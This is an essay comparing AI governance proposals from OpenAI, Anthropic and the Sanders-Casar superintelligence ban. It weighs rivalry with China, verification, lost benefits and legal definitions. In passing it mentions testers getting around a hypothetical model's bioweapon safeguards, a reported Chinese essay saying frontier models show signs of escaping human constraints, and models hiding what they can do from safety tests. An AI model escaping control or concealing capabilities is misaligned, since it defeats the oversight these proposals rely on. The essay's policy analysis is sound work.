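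Altman returned to the IAEA comparison at a summit in India in February 2026. In May, Lehane told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to start a global body, potentially with China as a member (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). Altman described a somewhat different organization in the Financial Times on July 1. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology.

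Access is a stronger incentive than anything the IAEA can offer by itself, because a country that broke the rules could lose something it used every day. But it works only while members have better AI than outsiders and agree to withhold it. Amodei's June essay relies on a similar incentive. It proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country willing to meet its standards. Altman's forum would be weaker in one respect than the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023. He said it could govern the labs and restrain unsafe racing, but the published description doesn't mention inspections.

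OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, called for common measurements, incident reports, and a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible. It also argued that the United States should lead. Altman argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council on September 23. At the same session, the United States rejected new global governance structures.

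That was a serious setback for a plan that depends on American leadership, but it did not end all cooperation. Amodei noted in November that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline can help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not limit what either may build.

### One model under three systems

Suppose a large lab with several billion dollars of AI revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. Before release, tests show the model can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. The lab adds safeguards, but testers can get around them.

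The licensing rules Altman described in 2023 might not cover the model in this example. He never gave a number for a computing threshold, and he meant to exempt the products of the time. The model uses about one and a half times the computing power that outside estimates give for GPT-4, so a high threshold might miss it. The list of capabilities he preferred would cover it, because the list included help with creating biological agents. The model would then fail a required safety test, and the agency would refuse the license. The lab could improve the safeguards and apply again, but it could not sell the model in the meantime.

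OpenAI's 2026 plan has no computing threshold and applies only to the most capable models. A model trained with about 10^26 operations might not qualify, since outside estimates put several models released in 2025 above that level. If it did qualify, CAISI would test it, report the danger and recommend stronger safeguards. The lab could still release it if it published the findings and its response. Doing so would carry legal risk, because the plan preserves liability for severe harm and victims' lawyers could cite CAISI's warning. If CAISI ran out of time, the lab could release the model without that warning. The only direct penalty would be the loss of some government business, since federal agencies could not use a frontier system without a recognized evaluation.

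Anthropic's framework covers this lab, which passes both the computing and the revenue tests. The lab would have to publish a summary of its results, and an independent evaluator would review its risk report. If either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, the agency could seek fines, block the lab's next models and, in an extreme case, restrict this one. If lawmakers chose the version that goes through the courts, a judge would have to approve these actions, though the agency could get temporary measures when the danger was imminent. If the evaluator judged the safeguards adequate but government scientists disagreed, the agency might be unable to act, depending on which limits Congress adopted.

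If an evaluation is late, OpenAI's 2026 plan lets the developer release its model anyway, while Anthropic's 2026 plan treats the missing evaluation as a violation. The difference is partly reasonable, because a lab can't speed up the government office that evaluates models under OpenAI's plan, but it can hire an evaluator in good time under Anthropic's. A lab that chooses its own evaluator may pick a lenient one, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

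If a start-up trained the same model on a research budget of $200 million, Altman's list of capabilities would still cover it, but Anthropic's framework would not, because the company would be below both financial thresholds. Lehane also wanted federal rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs. Exempting the start-up would protect a new competitor from the costs of regulation, but its model would be just as useful to someone trying to make a virus.

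## The arguments against a ban and the replies

More than two years before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban, OpenAI's leaders argued against stopping the development of superintelligence. In a May 2023 post on governing superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence." They said that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, the number of groups trying was growing quickly, and AI development was already heading towards it. Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime," and even that might fail.

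In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable." He has since changed his position on slowing AI and campaigned for pacing its development, but in November he still called a halt infeasible and undesirable.

Hassabis has been more open to stopping, provided that everyone stops. At Davos that January, he answered "I think so" when asked about a pause to give regulation and society time to catch up, according to Robert Wright's account, reposted as *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). A year earlier, he had told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, which "seems to be very difficult for the world to do."

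Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk did not sign the October 2025 statement, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, though this doesn't show that they oppose a ban. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Zuckerberg argued in July 2026 for giving people broad access to "personal superintelligence." In August Musk gave a reason why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore could not follow it (*Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, 2026). Both men spoke before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In an interview published on the day of the announcement in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman criticized both "doomerism" in the service of power and "blind optimism," but did not mention the bill.

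### Would rivals go ahead?

In a July 2024 op-ed, Altman argued that the world could have either AI led by the United States and its allies or authoritarian AI, and that "there is no third option." Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reports his warning that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data. But a ban that both sides kept would be a third option, so Altman's argument is incomplete without a reason to think they would break it.

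Amodei argues against a ban because he thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. He thinks authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, because powerful AI has huge economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. He would instead deny those countries advanced chips and let the democracies use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

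This argument also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. Max Tegmark rejected that assumption in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calling the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first loses control of it first. China's leaders would then have their own reasons to forbid it at home, whatever the United States did.

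How well Tegmark's reply works depends on whether governments expect to be able to control superintelligence. If both governments expect to lose control, each prefers to stop as long as the other does, and the main problem is trusting each other to do so. If either expects to have an obedient superintelligence, it gains by cheating whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about rivals is therefore about how hard superintelligence would be to control.

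The race can also continue because each lab believes it is racing less responsible rivals, which can't be true for every lab. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, said developers continue despite fearing extinction partly because they believe they are racing "other, less responsible AI developers."

Both sides can cite historical precedents. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program ever built. But China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for creating the first gene-edited babies, even though a lead in human genetic engineering might have been valuable. The Soviet case is the more worrying precedent for a ban on superintelligence because the Soviet government itself wanted the weapons.

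The Sanders-Casar bill would pause American development before any of the international agreements it calls for were in place. Amodei's objection applies much more strongly to that period than to a ban China had also accepted.

### What China might do

China's largest data centers have far less computing power than those in the US. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less efficient.

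Epoch's comparison suggests that the United States could stop for a while before China could match its largest training runs, at least while chip controls held. But Epoch compared individual sites rather than national totals, and China could spread a run over several sites. The gap also gives China a reason to join a ban, since the United States would have to stop while ahead, and a reason to cheat, since secret work during the ban could close the gap.

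Chinese AI models are close behind American ones. In May 2025 Altman told senators that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time," Fortune (2025) reported. By summer 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios. Its developer had released the weights for anyone to download, so an American ban could not recall the copies already downloaded.

A small gap between American and Chinese labs means China could exploit even a fairly short American pause. But some of China's progress may depend on American progress. Amodei wants tighter controls on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, because he thinks distillation helps China build powerful open models. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have no new American models to learn from and would probably slow down too, though it's hard to say by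 how much.

Warnings about losing control of AI have grown stronger in official Chinese publications. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it more plausible that Tegmark is right about China's interests, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

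Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control." A government could endorse that phrase and still build superintelligence if it believed it could control the result. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The talks are evidence that China will discuss limits, but they give little indication of whether it would accept a ban or the inspections to enforce one.

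Scientists have gone further than their governments in discussing cooperation on AI safety. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two Chinese AI researchers, joined a discussion that Sanders held at the Capitol in spring 2026, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders then urged Trump and Xi to let leading scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behavior. That would be a useful start, and it wouldn't require either country to stop building anything first.

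The United States may be at least as large an obstacle to an international ban as China. Responsible Statecraft reports that Bessent has argued the main danger to AI safety would come from a country other than America writing the world's rules. In September 2026 Trump attacked Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*), and then rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China has not had to decide whether to accept a ban because the United States has not offered one.

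### How much surveillance would a ban need?

OpenAI's warning about surveillance is based on the falling cost of building AI. Inspectors need to watch only a few buildings while only a few organizations can afford a frontier model. If the cost fell enough for thousands to afford one, inspectors would have to watch them all, and eventually perhaps anyone with a room full of computers.

Today inspectors could focus on chips and data centers, as OpenAI hoped its proposed inspection agency would. The records used by that agency would also help inspectors find a banned project.

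In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rules would cover many universities and medium-sized companies, but not people's laptops.

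Even a limit this strict would weaken over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^24 in about four and a half years, and a developer could train it without crossing the draft's limit.

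The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which would make the limit hold for longer if it worked. But governments would then have to police what researchers study and publish as well as where chips go, which is much closer to the regime OpenAI warned about. OpenAI's objection is weak against a ban lasting a few years but much stronger against a permanent one.

The labs have also become more optimistic about verification. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that in June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a global agreement on how to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, with a mechanism for checking that competitors complied. Days later Altman and Pachocki called for an international organization that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything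 is not the future we want*. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI. If inspectors can verify a pause, they can also verify a ban for as long as their methods keep working.

### Do the same arguments count against licensing?

A national license has the same problem with rivals as a national ban, because an American regulator can't stop a Chinese lab by refusing it a license. Altman recognized this in 2025, when he told senators that winning would require regulation that "does not slow us down." How much a license helps rivals depends on how long it delays American labs. A three-month review would reduce a lead only slightly, but a regulator that refused to license any superintelligence for ten years would give rivals as much time as a ten-year ban.

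An international license would need much the same monitoring of computing power as an international ban. Inspectors would have to find unlicensed projects, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide a data center from either system. Hassabis's point that rules need wide agreement applies to both.

The labs' best answer is that states comply more readily when they keep the benefits of a technology. Amodei's coalition of democracies relies on this, since outsiders would have more reason to join as its members shared the economic gains from AI. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to nuclear power.

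This is an advantage of licensing, but a ban can offer part of the same bargain. States could keep and share ordinary AI while giving up superintelligence, much as they kept nuclear reactors but gave up bombs. Under Amodei's version of licensing, the coalition would also deny chips to China, the country whose cooperation matters most, until it joined. This would give China a strong reason to build an independent supply that no one else could inspect or cut off.

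Advocates of a ban can reply that it is easier to verify than a safety standard. The INF Treaty of 1987, for example, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Once they were gone, a single such missile was proof of a violation, so inspectors did not have to count how many each side had. A safety standard for AI is much harder to check, because governments must agree on the tests and on whether a model is hiding what it can do.

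A limit on computing power would be a bright line of this kind, but a ban on superintelligence or recursive self-improvement would not, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to design its next model, and an inspector outside the building can't tell which it is doing. Even clear lines need enforcement. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

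Some ban advocates want both controls. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the UN session that September, called on every country to require licenses before development and before release, and to halt recursive self-improvement. Each country could start without waiting for a treaty, but the rivalry problem would remain until most had done so.

### Are the lost benefits too large?

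The first reason OpenAI gave in 2023 for building superintelligence was that it would lead to a much better world. Amodei hopes for a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. Altman argues that the benefits far outweigh misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

Society can recover from scams and most hacks, but it might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic," so Altman's comparison doesn't settle whether to build them.

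Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean 60 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one point, even ignoring future generations.

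The same arithmetic makes a permanent ban harder to defend. On these assumptions, eliminating a 20% risk would justify a delay of about 27 years, but not an unlimited delay. Counting future generations would justify a much longer delay, but a delay in which nobody learned how to make AI safer would only postpone the danger. These points favor a ban with conditions for lifting it, like the one in the 2025 statement, over the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill.

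Ban advocates also dispute how much of the benefit requires superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the 2025 statement, wants "specific AI tools" that help cure diseases, Enterprise AI World reports. There is good evidence that AI can do a great deal before it reaches superintelligence. In summer 2026 OpenAI credited an internal version of its Astra model with advances on ten major open mathematical problems. But the Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on models like Astra, so its sponsors can't claim that their plan would preserve all of those benefits.

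Zuckerberg argues that wide access to superintelligence would guard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Sanders has a similar concern but wants a ban, refusing to leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (quoted in Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). Of the three approaches, licensing addresses this concern least well, because it would leave superintelligence to the few companies that qualified.

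### Can a law define what it bans?

The Sanders-Casar bill shows how easily a ban on future AI can cover today's AI. Reason points out that the bill's clause on AI research uses the word "automate" without a qualifier, so a system that automated research could be illegal even if it sped up the work only slightly.

A narrower definition would avoid the problem, but a ban based on it could apply too late. The definition in the 2025 statement's note, for example, excludes current models, but nobody could be sure that a system met it until someone had built and tested the system. To prevent superintelligence, a law has to forbid some earlier step, and it will then also forbid some work that would never have led to superintelligence.

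Chemical weapons law has the same difficulty because some ingredients also have peaceful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into lists with different controls, and its rules also depend on what a chemical is for. Purpose is harder to establish for AI, because a model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them.

Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would leave most uses of AI alone, and he thinks it might attract Republican support. It would still need the definition that the larger bill lacks. Amodei reports that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so Congress would have to decide how much human involvement would make the work legal.

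Licensing needs a definition too, and the list of dangerous capabilities that Altman gave the Senate in 2023 was no more precise. But a mistake in a licensing law is easier to correct, because the regulator can license a harmless model that the law covers by accident. Under a ban, the developer would have to persuade a court that the law doesn't apply or wait for Congress to change it.
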